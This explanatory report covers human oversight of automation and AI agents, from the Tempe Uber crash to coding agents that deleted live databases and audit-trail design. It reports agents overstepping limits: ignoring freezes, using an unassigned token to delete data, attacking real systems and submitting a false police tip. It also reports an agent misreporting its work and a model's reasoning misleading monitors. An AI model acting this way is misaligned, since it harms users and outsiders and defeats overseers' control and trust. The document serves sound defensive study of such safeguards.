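Bainbridge also argues that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, which tends to include the hardest cases. An operator who only watches loses the ability to handle them, because manual skill and knowledge both fade without use. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from an automated system in an emergency gets no such preparation, and something has usually already gone wrong.

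This only partly fits the Tempe crash. Uber's system did handle the routine driving and leave the driver a case it couldn't classify. But braking for a pedestrian is a common skill, and the NTSB ruled out inexperience as a factor. Her attention didn't fade after half an hour either, since the show was already streaming when the car reached the public road. More likely, she had come to trust the car over earlier trips. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

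Bainbridge recommended automatic alarms, regular practice at manual control and simulator training. She warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Seeded errors can also reduce trust, and a safety driver should face them only on a closed track or in a simulator.

### The time a person needs

Even perfect attention is useless if the harm comes too soon. A person on the loop can prevent harm only if:

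time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to harm

Time to act starts at the first sign of trouble the person could see, and it includes the time the action needs to take effect, such as a car's stopping time.

In Tempe, the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was about 243 feet ahead and just entering the next lane. The car needed 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop from 44 mph. The NTSB concluded that a driver who braked within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped before reaching her.

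That estimate is cautious, because a braking car covers less ground than one moving at full speed. At the deceleration police measured there, the Volvo needed about 70 feet to stop, which it would have covered in 1.1 seconds without braking. The driver therefore had roughly 2.8 seconds to start braking.

Suppose an attentive driver takes 0.7 seconds to notice a pedestrian, 0.5 to recognize the danger and 0.3 to reach the brake. The car takes another 1.1 seconds to stop, so the driver needs 2.6 seconds of the 3.9 available. A driver who first looks at a phone for three seconds needs 5.6. The Tempe driver looked up with about one second left, so she could not have stopped in time even if she had reacted instantly.

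A safety driver may also need longer to understand a situation than an ordinary driver, who brakes on seeing someone in the road. She has to judge whether the car is about to brake by itself, and Uber expected its drivers to step in only when a collision was imminent. Waiting one second to see what the car does would use up most of the 1.3 seconds to spare.

Alerts help only if they come early enough for the driver to act. Volvo's collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, leaving about 1.4 seconds to react. Uber's alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to stop the car.

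### Servers and payments

The same inequality applies to an automated security response. Suppose an AI agent mistakes a software update for an attack and disconnects one office computer every two seconds. An analyst notices after one minute, takes four more minutes to recognise the mistake and then needs ten seconds to stop the agent. By then it has disconnected 155 computers. If the company has 2,000 computers, stopping the agent is still worthwhile, but it comes too late to prevent the first 155 disconnections. The emergency shutdown that CERT-In recommends for AI agents has the same limitation.

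With payments, a single action can cause the entire loss. Suppose an AI system sends a supplier's money to a fraudster by instant transfer, and the money is out of reach in ten seconds. A clerk who needs two minutes to notice and four to investigate and cancel would be too late, but she could stop the payment if the bank held transfers to new recipients for 30 minutes.

The clerk's workload also matters, because she can't understand a payment until she gets to it. If ten suspicious payments arrive together, she stops the first after six minutes and the sixth after 26. She would finish the seventh just as the hold expires, so at least three of the ten go through, even though she would have had plenty of time to stop any of them if it had arrived alone.

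Bainbridge similarly argued that manual shutdown is usable if the process can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If a failure does damage within seconds, the response must be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

### What Uber changed

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and dropped the one-second delay. It also limited its cars to 25 mph. At that speed, a car takes 6.6 seconds to travel 243 feet, instead of 3.9. Because the car also stops in a shorter distance, the driver has about six seconds to start braking, more than twice as long as at 44 mph.

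A new camera system sounded a chime when a driver looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. In the Tempe crash, a chime after three seconds would have sounded three seconds before impact, possibly in time, but a chime after five seconds would have been too late. The reports may matter more than the chime, because a supervisor would have learned of the driver's long glances away from the road well before the night of the crash.

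Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a compulsory break after two. Two hours is still four times the half-hour in Bainbridge's paper, though a city street offers more to look at than an idle control panel.

### Robotaxis and remote staff

Several companies now run vehicles with no safety driver. Motional's cars typically still have a person supervising on board, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The report is based on seven companies' answers to questions the senator sent in February 2026. All seven employ people who help the vehicles from a distance, but few of these people can drive one remotely.

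Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told the senator that its remote staff can only offer information or advice, which the truck follows if it can do so safely. The other companies' letters describe somewhat different powers:

| Person | What the person can do | Can they brake a car at speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver on board | Steer and brake at any time | Yes |
| Remote adviser at Waymo, Zoox or Aurora | Answer the vehicle's questions or suggest a path, which the vehicle can reject | No |
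| Remote assistant at May Mobility | Suggest manoeuvres, or approve ones outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | No |
| Remote operator at Tesla | Advise the car and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph, taking over only at 2 mph or less | No |

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). The agents do not watch the cars continuously. When a car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle it might drive around, it sends a query and keeps driving itself, and an agent answers within seconds. Waymo says in its letter that this system isn't meant for avoiding collisions, and a reply that took several seconds would have come too late to prevent the Tempe crash.

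These companies have in effect followed Bainbridge's advice on fast failures and made the emergency response automatic, so safety depends on how good the software is. Waymo reports that over their first 127 million fully autonomous miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers had in the same areas. This is strong evidence that a car doesn't need a person watching it at all times, although it doesn't show whether an attentive safety driver would have prevented some of the remaining crashes.

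Remote help suits a stopped car because the helper has time to think, but it may not be enough to get the car moving. WTAG's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US road safety regulator told robotaxi companies to stop their cars from blocking emergency crews. If a robotaxi is blocking a fire engine and its software rejects an adviser's suggested path, the adviser can't clear the way, but a Tesla operator could drive the car aside. At Waymo, only an event response team in the United States can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The team's tool moves the car at 2 mph from a fast road onto the shoulder, and as of February the team had used it only in training.

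Advice from remote staff can also cause harm. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote agent gave the car wrong information. All seven companies had said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. One incident doesn't show how often that safeguard fails, and none of the companies would disclose how often remote staff intervene. Waymo says it checks with every software release that its cars refuse unsafe suggestions, but it doesn't report in its letter how many the cars accept.

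## A deleted database and the limits set on autonomous actions

Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car moves it at 2 mph, so even a careless operator can do little damage. Organisations can limit AI agents similarly, so that preventing harm doesn't depend on a person noticing a mistake in time. Replit, whose coding agent builds software from plain-language descriptions, had no such limit in July 2025, when the agent deleted a customer's live database.

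### A deletion during a freeze

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything without his permission. According to SaaStr, the agent's database queries came back empty, and it then ran commands that deleted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records.

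Replit used a single database for testing and live data, so an agent that could change test data could also change live data. Lemkin had assumed there were two databases. The software didn't enforce the freeze either. On 20 July he posted that users had no way to enforce a freeze, and he said the agent broke his again seconds later (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs*, 2025).

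When Lemkin asked about the deletion, the agent generated a confession that described the episode as "a catastrophic failure on my part" and attributed it to panic (Fortune, 2025). The confession is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible apology without any record of why it generated the earlier command.

The agent's replies also wrongly stated that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved version, was impossible because the agent had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. The Stack quotes Replit documentation that listed database changes among the things a rollback covers. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Most of the other details come from Lemkin's posts,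 but Masad confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

Within days, Masad announced separate databases for testing and live data, better rollbacks and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. SaaStr objects that a planning mode doesn't freeze an agent that is building something.

According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can currently read live data through a read-only copy but can't change the live database. However, if it removes a column from the test database, the same change reaches the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy and waits for approval. A user who approves without reading the warning can still lose live data.

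### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 another coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

1. The agent was working in a test environment when a credential didn't match.
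2. It searched for another and found a token, a digital key, in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains.
3. It used the token to instruct Railway, the cloud company that stored PocketOS's data, to delete a storage volume.
4. Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the live database, without asking for confirmation. The backups disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The company also confirmed the recovery to Live Science (*I violated every principle I was given*).

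Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's on how the deletion happened but differs on the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says that tokens with narrower powers existed, but admits that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

Abdelwahab also acknowledges that Railway handled deletions inconsistently. Customers who deleted a volume on its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion sent by software took effect immediately. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee explains this difference to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour period to requests from software, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

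Many people online blamed Crane, as shown by the headline *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") (Baba Aissa, 2026). He had left a powerful token where the agent could find it, but he says he didn't know the token allowed deletions, and other customers could easily have made the same mistake.

### What 290 reports of file damage have in common

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 point out a weakness. Agents had wiped whole drives, overwritten working programs and leaked passwords.

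Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had allowed everything in advance, and in 31, the request did not show what the command would do (some reports involved both). Reading those requests more closely would not have helped, since a request to run setup.py, for example, doesn't show the code in that file.

In 68% of the reports where the researchers could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account. An organisation that waits for an agent to report its own mistakes will therefore miss most of them. Of the reports with a known outcome, 40% described damage that nobody could fully reverse.

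These figures don't show how often agents damage files, because few people post about a session that went well. The study probably also misses harm that nobody noticed.

### Instructions and enforced limits

Lemkin's eleven warnings were instructions, which are text that the model receives. Removing the agent's permission to write to the database would have been an enforced limit, which is part of the system around the model and holds whatever the model generates. Crane's project also had written safety rules, and after the deletion he concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing".

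In 56 of the 290 reports, the model failed to follow an instruction. Sometimes it ignored one that it had acknowledged. But in 28 reports, the software had removed the instruction from the model's working text when it shortened a long session to make room. A model that followed instructions more reliably would help with the first problem but not the second.

Some enforced limits are also easy to get around. Several coding tools filter commands by their wording, for example by blocking "rm", the usual command for deleting files. But an agent can still delete a file with a line of Python. A limit on the file itself is more reliable, because it applies however the agent tries to delete the file.

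### Ways to restrict an agent

A read-only credential would have let Replit's agent query the database but not delete records. In Crane's case, a narrower token might not have been enough. Railway's narrower tokens restrict where a program can act, such as a single project or environment, but a token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete its data. Crane therefore wants tokens that also restrict the type of action. Even these protect a company only if the agent can't find more powerful tokens on the same machine, since the agent in Crane's case used a token nobody had given it.

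With **separate test and production systems**, the Replit agent would have deleted only test records. PocketOS had a test environment, but the token worked outside it. Test and production systems therefore need different credentials as well as different databases.

**Spending and volume caps.** Lemkin ran up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days, on a plan that cost $25 a month. He didn't mind, but a $100 cap would have stopped the agent until he raised it. A cap on deletions has to limit the amount of data deleted, not just the number of commands. A limit of 20 deleted records a day would have saved nearly all of Lemkin's 2,400 records. Crane lost everything to a single command, so a limit of 20 commands a day would not have prevented the loss.

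A dry run shows what a command would change without changing it. It would have helped Crane if it had warned him that the volume held live data. The study that collected the 290 reports also introduced a similar safeguard, a file system called YoloFS that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents that could inspect the results noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes.

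**Delayed execution with an undo period.** Railway's 48-hour undo period would have let Crane reverse the deletion himself on Friday afternoon. But a company that closes for the weekend might not discover a Friday deletion until Monday, after the period has ended. An undo period needs to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the mistake. It also can't reverse a password leak, because the attacker would still know the password.

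Restoring the agent to an earlier state is less useful than restoring the data. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs by AI agents and judged that restoring the agent would have been enough in only 35. In most of the others, the agent had a faulty plan or policy that it would have followed again after being restored.

Amazon introduced two-person approval, in the form of peer review for production access, after an incident in December 2025. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, reports that engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system, and that it deleted and recreated the environment, interrupting a customer service for 13 hours. Amazon says the disruption was limited to a tool that displays customers' costs, and blames misconfigured access controls. According to The Stack, the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and Amazon didn't specify who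 counts as a peer.

The agent must also be unable to give the approvals itself. Crane suggests making the user type a volume's name before deleting it, but an agent can type the name too. A code sent to a colleague's phone is safer, provided the agent can't read the messages.

Crane describes a Cursor agent that acknowledged a user's message, "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and then ran more commands. A real emergency stop would cut the agent's network connection or cancel its credentials from another account. It would not have saved PocketOS's database, because no person could have used it within nine seconds. It would help against an agent that keeps making things worse while trying to repair its first mistake, a pattern Abdelwahab considers typical.

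### Which actions are critical

Because CERT-In doesn't define critical actions, each organisation needs its own list. It can draw one up by asking four things about each action: whether staff can reverse it, how much it can affect, who bears the harm, and how long a mistake would go unnoticed. For an agent at a car rental firm, the answers might be:

| Action | Can staff reverse it? | Most it can affect | Who bears the harm | Time to notice | Critical? |
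|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a test database | Yes, in an hour | One project | A developer | Minutes | No |
| Delete the live bookings | Only from a backup | Every booking | Customers at the counter | Hours | Yes |
| Email customers a new pick-up time | No | Every customer | Customers | Hours | Yes, if sent to many |
| Charge a late fee | Yes, by refund | One customer | That customer | Three weeks | No, but it needs a daily cap |

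The last row is easy to get wrong. A single mistaken fee is minor, but if the agent charges 30 a day and customers complain only when they read their card statements three weeks later, the firm will have overcharged 630 people. A cap of five fees a day would limit the number to 105.

The scale of possible harm should be judged by what the agent's permissions allow, not by what it normally does. Crane's token gave far more access than its modest purpose required. Harm to outsiders deserves extra weight because they can't protect themselves. The people waiting for rental cars had not chosen Cursor or Railway and had probably never heard of either.

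The list can change as the controls improve. Deleting a storage volume is critical if it takes effect immediately. If the firm has a week to undo the deletion and two employees get an alert, it may no longer need advance approval, though the firm would still have to consider the hours its bookings were unavailable.

### A refund agent with three tiers

Suppose an online shop has an agent that reads complaints and issues refunds. The shop sets three tiers:

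| Tier | Refund | What happens | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to €50, to the card that paid | The agent pays at once | €2,000 a day in total |
| 2 | Above €50 and up to €500, to the card that paid | The payment waits one working day, and an employee can cancel it | €5,000 a day in total |
| 3 | Above €500, or to any other account | The agent prepares the refund, and an employee must release it | Ten a day, each of at most €3,000 |

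The payment system enforces the tiers, and the agent can't edit them. The system also allows only one automatic refund per order, because otherwise the agent could pay out €500 in ten refunds of €50.

This rule also protects the shop when an agent restarts. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent restored to an earlier state can repeat payments it has already made. Ordinary software avoids this by giving each request an identifier and rejecting duplicates, but an agent may word the repeated request differently, which produces a new identifier. The shop should therefore check the order number.

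On an ordinary day, the agent might handle 80 refunds in tier 1, 15 in tier 2 and four in tier 3. An employee who spends two minutes checking each tier 2 refund and five checking each tier 3 refund needs 50 minutes. Checking the tier 1 refunds as well, at two minutes each, would bring the total to three and a half hours.

Suppose fraudsters find wording that makes the agent accept any claim, and the shop takes two days to notice. Without a cap, 1,000 false claims a day for €50 each would cost the shop €100,000 over the two days. With the cap, it loses at most €4,000 in tier 1. In tier 2, up to €10,000 in false refunds reaches the employee, who would miss up to €4,000 of it at the 60% detection rate used in the first section, assuming that large and small frauds are equally easy to spot.

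The greatest danger is in tier 3, where a person approves every payment. Twenty false refunds of €3,000 come to €60,000, and an employee who stops 60% of them still releases €24,000. A second approver who independently catches 60% of the rest would reduce the loss to €9,600, but one who misses 80% of what the first missed would reduce it only to €19,200. Limiting the tier to €6,000 a day is more dependable, because it reduces the expected loss to €4,800 even with one approver.

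The caps will sometimes stop genuine refunds. If the shop sells a batch of faulty kettles, refunds may reach the tier 1 limit by noon. An employee should then get an alert and be able to raise that day's limit after checking why claims have increased.

### How restricted deployed agents are

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on current practice. It analyses survey answers from people who build agents, covering 86 systems that were in use or on trial. In 68% of systems, the agent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it ran fewer than five. Only 60 respondents answered this question, so the 68% represents about 41 systems. The finding in the first section that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation comes from just 31 answers.

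The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, 16 of which had their agents follow a sequence of tasks set in advance. In one insurance system, for example, the agent always looks up a patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Another team's agent investigates faults in live systems but can only write reports, leaving engineers to make the repairs. Only one team let its agent explore without a fixed plan, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks.

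Teams limited the number of steps agents could take, partly because the agents' plans were unpredictable and partly to save time. A step limit helps against errors that build up over a long run, but the number of steps is a poor measure of how much harm an agent can do. The agent at PocketOS destroyed the database with a single request, which a ten-step limit would have allowed.

The survey may also make agents look more restricted than they now are. Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, mostly through their own professional networks and events for agent developers. Since then, Anthropic has made it normal for Claude Code to work much longer without interruption.

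### The costs of restriction

Every restriction makes an agent somewhat less useful. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 80% of respondents with deployed agents wanted higher productivity, and an agent that waits an hour for approval may not raise it much. However, about two thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and some teams said their agents were still ten times faster than people. A short delay before a critical action matters little for such systems, but it matters more for the five interviewed teams whose agents had to respond immediately, including those that built telephone agents.

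Blocked work is a more serious problem. Sandboxes, which confine an agent to certain files, stopped legitimate tests and builds in some of the 290 reports. The software then repeatedly offered to run the command outside the sandbox, and some users responded by turning the sandbox off. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

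A narrower exception, such as permission to delete files in one folder for an hour, would have been enough for that user. Letting agents act but making their changes reversible can also make users less tempted to remove safeguards. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS and agents with ordinary safeguards both succeeded 99% of the time, but those using YoloFS needed fewer decisions from the user. However, the researchers were testing their own system, and it covers only files, so it can't undo a payment or an email.

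Companies can also let someone other than the person rushing to finish a task set the limits. Railway lets a team's administrators disable certain actions for everyone else, but when Abdelwahab described the feature, it covered only two network settings and not deletion. A founder who works alone has no separate administrator, so she depends more on the provider's defaults and will probably create whichever token is easiest to create, even if it can delete everything.

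## Agent actions found in the logs: what an audit trail must record

An organisation can only restrict the actions it has thought of. In July 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). One of the pages was a Philadelphia police appeal for help with an unsolved murder. Late on 18 July the model submitted a tip written as if by a witness who recalled someone matching the description near the scene.

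The police system flagged the tip as spam, for reasons officials haven't explained, so it never reached the detectives. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

### Two disclosures in October

The false tip is one of the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, or used link shorteners to get around the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

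Six days later, CERT-In issued advisory CIAD-2026-0049, which it rated critical. Several AI companies had told the agency that, during research and evaluation, their models had gone beyond their assigned tasks and read business records on Indian organisations' live systems, including some personal or confidential records. None of those organisations had noticed the access. In every case, the AI company found it in an internal review and disclosed it voluntarily.

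The two disclosures may not be about the same events. CERT-In names neither the AI companies nor the organisations affected, and Anthropic names only the Philadelphia police and da.gd, a link-shortening service.

Anthropic itself calls the impact of its cases minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company's report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed. Outsiders therefore can't work out how often Claude does such things.

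In both disclosures, the AI companies used records to find the actions afterwards, but the records didn't prevent any of them. Someone who had read the Philadelphia transcript the next morning could have warned the police 80 days earlier. In the Indian cases, CERT-In also saw agents use the same weakness again in separate operations, which might have been prevented if someone had read the first record promptly. Reviewers have even less time when agents are hostile. In a criminal campaign described in the same advisory, AI tools cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours, so checking the logs weekly would have been too late.

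### Searching millions of transcripts

Reading the logs is a large task. In its assessment of 9 September, Anthropic describes searching for cases where Claude had broken into outside systems during security tests. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the full records of individual runs, and found three incidents. But the scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident from January among them.

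Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. It first selected the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude read them. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 85 working years, so a company with this many records has to let software do most of the reading.

The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, but four known incidents are a small test of the search. A search that detects only 40% of such incidents could plausibly find all four, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it ran the search.

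Software can also check each action before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. According to Rijo, Anthropic says its new tooling blocked every case in the October report, but the company has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that the tooling is reliable. That caution is sensible because known cases are easier to block than new ones.

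### The fields of a usable record

The online shop in the previous section has an agent that prepares refunds, and an employee must release any refund above €500. Suppose a customer writes that an espresso machine never arrived. A complete record of the refund might look like this:

| Field | What to store | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Everything the agent received or read | Customer's message of 3 November; order 55310; carrier's tracking page |
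| Model and configuration version | The exact model, instructions and settings | Refund agent 4.2, instruction file 31 |
| Output | The proposal, word for word | Refund €640 to the card that paid; three-line summary for the reviewer |
| Tools called | Each call and what came back | Order lookup: paid, €640. Carrier lookup: "delivered, photo available" |
| Permissions held | What the agent's account could actually do | Read orders; pay up to €50; prepare larger refunds |
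| Reviewer | One named person, never a shared account | Ana, employee 14 |
| What the reviewer saw | A copy of the screen and a list of documents opened | The summary, which left out the delivery photo; no documents opened |
| Time taken | From the request appearing to the decision | 22 seconds |
| Decision | Approved, rejected or changed | Approved at 10:43:10 UTC on 4 November |
| Reason | The reviewer's own words | "Parcel lost" |
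| Final effect | What happened, according to the system that did it | Payment system sent €640 at 10:43:12 UTC |

Two weeks later, the carrier's photo turns out to show the machine in the customer's hallway. If the shop had stored only Ana's name and her approval, she would look careless. The full record shows that 22 seconds was too short for a proper check and that the agent's summary had left out the one fact that mattered. The same fault could mislead every other reviewer, so the shop has to correct the summary as well as talk to Ana. It should add the discovery to the log as a new entry and leave the old one unchanged.

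The permissions field should record what a test shows the agent can reach, not the intended settings. In all four break-ins that Anthropic found, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. A log of the intended settings would have been wrong each time. An accurate field would also have let Anthropic pick out the transcripts with internet access without searching 481 million transcripts for web addresses.

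The record of an action's final effect should come from the system that carried out the action, because an agent's report of its own success can be false. Replit's agent, for instance, wrongly told its user that nobody could restore his database. When an action affects someone outside the organisation, the organisation may have to ask them what happened. Anthropic's transcript could show that Claude had submitted the form in Philadelphia, but only the police could say whether a detective had acted on it.

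The log should also record actions that need no approval. If the agent pays a €30 refund by itself, the reviewer field should contain "none", so that an auditor can tell an automatic payment from a missing record. The agent's account must not have permission to change or delete entries.

### Chaining the entries

Someone who wants to hide a mistake may alter the log afterwards. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash is a short code calculated from text by a fixed rule, and changing the text almost always changes the code. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the previous entry's hash.

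A toy rule is enough to show how this works. Add the refund to the previous hash, multiply by 37 and keep the last four digits:

| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €640 | (0 + 640) × 37 = 23,680 | 3680 |
| 2 | €1,150 | (3,680 + 1,150) × 37 = 178,710 | 8710 |
| 3 | €845 | (8,710 + 845) × 37 = 353,535 | 3535 |

Suppose a dishonest employee changes the second refund to €150 to hide an overpayment. The rule now gives 1710 for that entry, which doesn't match the stored 8710. If he replaces the stored hash as well, the third entry's hash no longer matches, and he has to change it to 4535. He can change every later hash in the same way, which makes the forged chain consistent.

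The shop therefore needs to keep the latest hash somewhere he can't reach. If it emails the hash to an outside accountant every evening, the accountant will have 3535, and a chain that ends in 4535 will show that entries were changed. The outside copy also makes it possible to detect when someone has deleted the last few entries.

The toy rule is easy to evade. Changing €1,150 to €11,150 leaves the hash at 8710, because the rule uses only the last four digits. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which covers every character of an entry and produces a 64-character code. Its designers meant to make it impractical to find a second text with the same code.

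A hash chain protects only what is in the log. If the agent's software never recorded a refund, or recorded a false reason for it, the chain will still be valid. The shop can find missing refunds by comparing the log with its bank statement.

### Clocks and time zones

The chain establishes the order of entries within one log, but a refund is recorded in the agent's log, the approval system's and the bank's. To show that Ana approved the espresso refund before the money left, the shop needs synchronised clocks across all three systems, which CERT-In's November guidelines call for.

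The payment system can also copy the approval's hash into its own entry. That hash couldn't have existed before the approval, so the approval must have come before the entry, even if a clock is wrong.

Every time stamp needs a time zone so that investigators can compare the records of different organisations. The Philadelphia police put the false tip at 11:27 p.m. local time on 18 July, which was 3:27 a.m. on 19 July in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Many computer logs use UTC, and an engineer who searched such a log for 18 July would not have found the tip.

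### Why the model's own explanation isn't proof

The table has a field for the reviewer's reason but none for the agent's. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the log should store this reasoning with the output because it gives investigators leads. But Anthropic found that it doesn't establish why the model acted.

In July, Anthropic reported that Claude seemed to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. The evidence was that Claude repeatedly described the internet as simulated in its reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

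Researchers tested whether Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation. They restarted the model from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. If the belief had caused the attack, weakening it should have reduced the attacks. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but they didn't meaningfully change what it did until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped.

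Two other tests supported the same conclusion. Fresh copies of the model, shown single results from the incident without the preceding steps, were much more likely to recognise a real system. When researchers questioned the model afterwards, it admitted possible harm more readily if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

A misleading explanation can also fool the software that reads the logs. Anthropic tested new monitors that search the models' reasoning for sabotage and recklessness. They would have failed on the Mythos 5 transcript because its repeated references to a simulation led them to treat the actions as harmless. A monitor should therefore judge the actions and their effects separately from the reasoning. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which doesn't receive the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

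### Why a rerun may turn out differently

An organisation that didn't store an output can't count on getting it back by running the model again. Language models usually pick each word with some randomness, the provider may have updated the model, and a web page the agent read may have changed. Longer tasks are harder to reproduce. If an agent repeats its earlier choice 95% of the time at each of 20 steps, it repeats the whole sequence only 36% of the time.

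An unreleased research model involved in Anthropic's incidents eventually identified its target as real and stopped the attack. When researchers restarted it from various points in the transcript, it usually continued attacking. Reviewers need both records to know that the model did stop the original attack and that this makes it look safer than it is.

Reruns can measure how often a model does something and what changes that. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target in its exercise. In reruns with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The shop could test its refund agent the same way, running the espresso case 50 times as it was and 50 times with an instruction to mention delivery photos. If the photo appears in 10 summaries in the first batch and 48 in the second, the shop has found a fix, whatever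 explanation the agent gives for leaving the photo out.

These experiments leave it unclear how newer models would behave on a real system. Anthropic notes that in its replications, these models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. A refund agent is easier to test because a copy of an old complaint looks much like a new one.

### Measuring the reviewers

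The same records show how well the people do. Suppose three employees at the shop each review 410 refunds in a quarter, and the shop has mixed in 20 false claims per person as seeded errors:

| Reviewer | Override rate | Median time per decision | Seeded errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 25 seconds | 9 of 20 |
| Bo | 9% | 140 seconds | 15 of 20 |
| Carla | 9% | 60 seconds | 8 of 20 |

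By override rate alone, Carla looks as vigilant as Bo and far more vigilant than Ana. But she did only about as well as Ana on the seeded errors, so many of her overrides were probably on genuine claims. The shop should treat even the seeded-error results with caution, because two equally good reviewers would differ by as much as Bo and Carla about 5% of the time by chance.

The override rate can fall because the agent has improved, as may have happened with Claude Code, but a manager who watches only that rate will think the reviewer has become careless. To find out which has happened, someone has to thoroughly recheck a random sample of refunds and count the agent's errors.

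The system records **seconds per decision** as the time a request was open, which can be longer than the time anyone spent looking at it. If a reviewer opens five requests in separate tabs and goes to lunch, all five will show long review times. Averages and medians also hide rushed decisions. Bo's median would still be 140 seconds if he had approved 40% of his refunds in three seconds each, so the shop should also look at the share of very fast approvals.

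**Detection of seeded errors.** Reviewers may learn to recognise seeded errors, for instance because all the invented customers joined on the same day. They could also look the errors up if the log marks them, so someone outside the team should keep the list. Testers can only plant the kinds of mistake they have imagined. If Anthropic had planted errors in July, it might well have tested for purchases and logins, which its instructions already covered, and not for false tips to the police.

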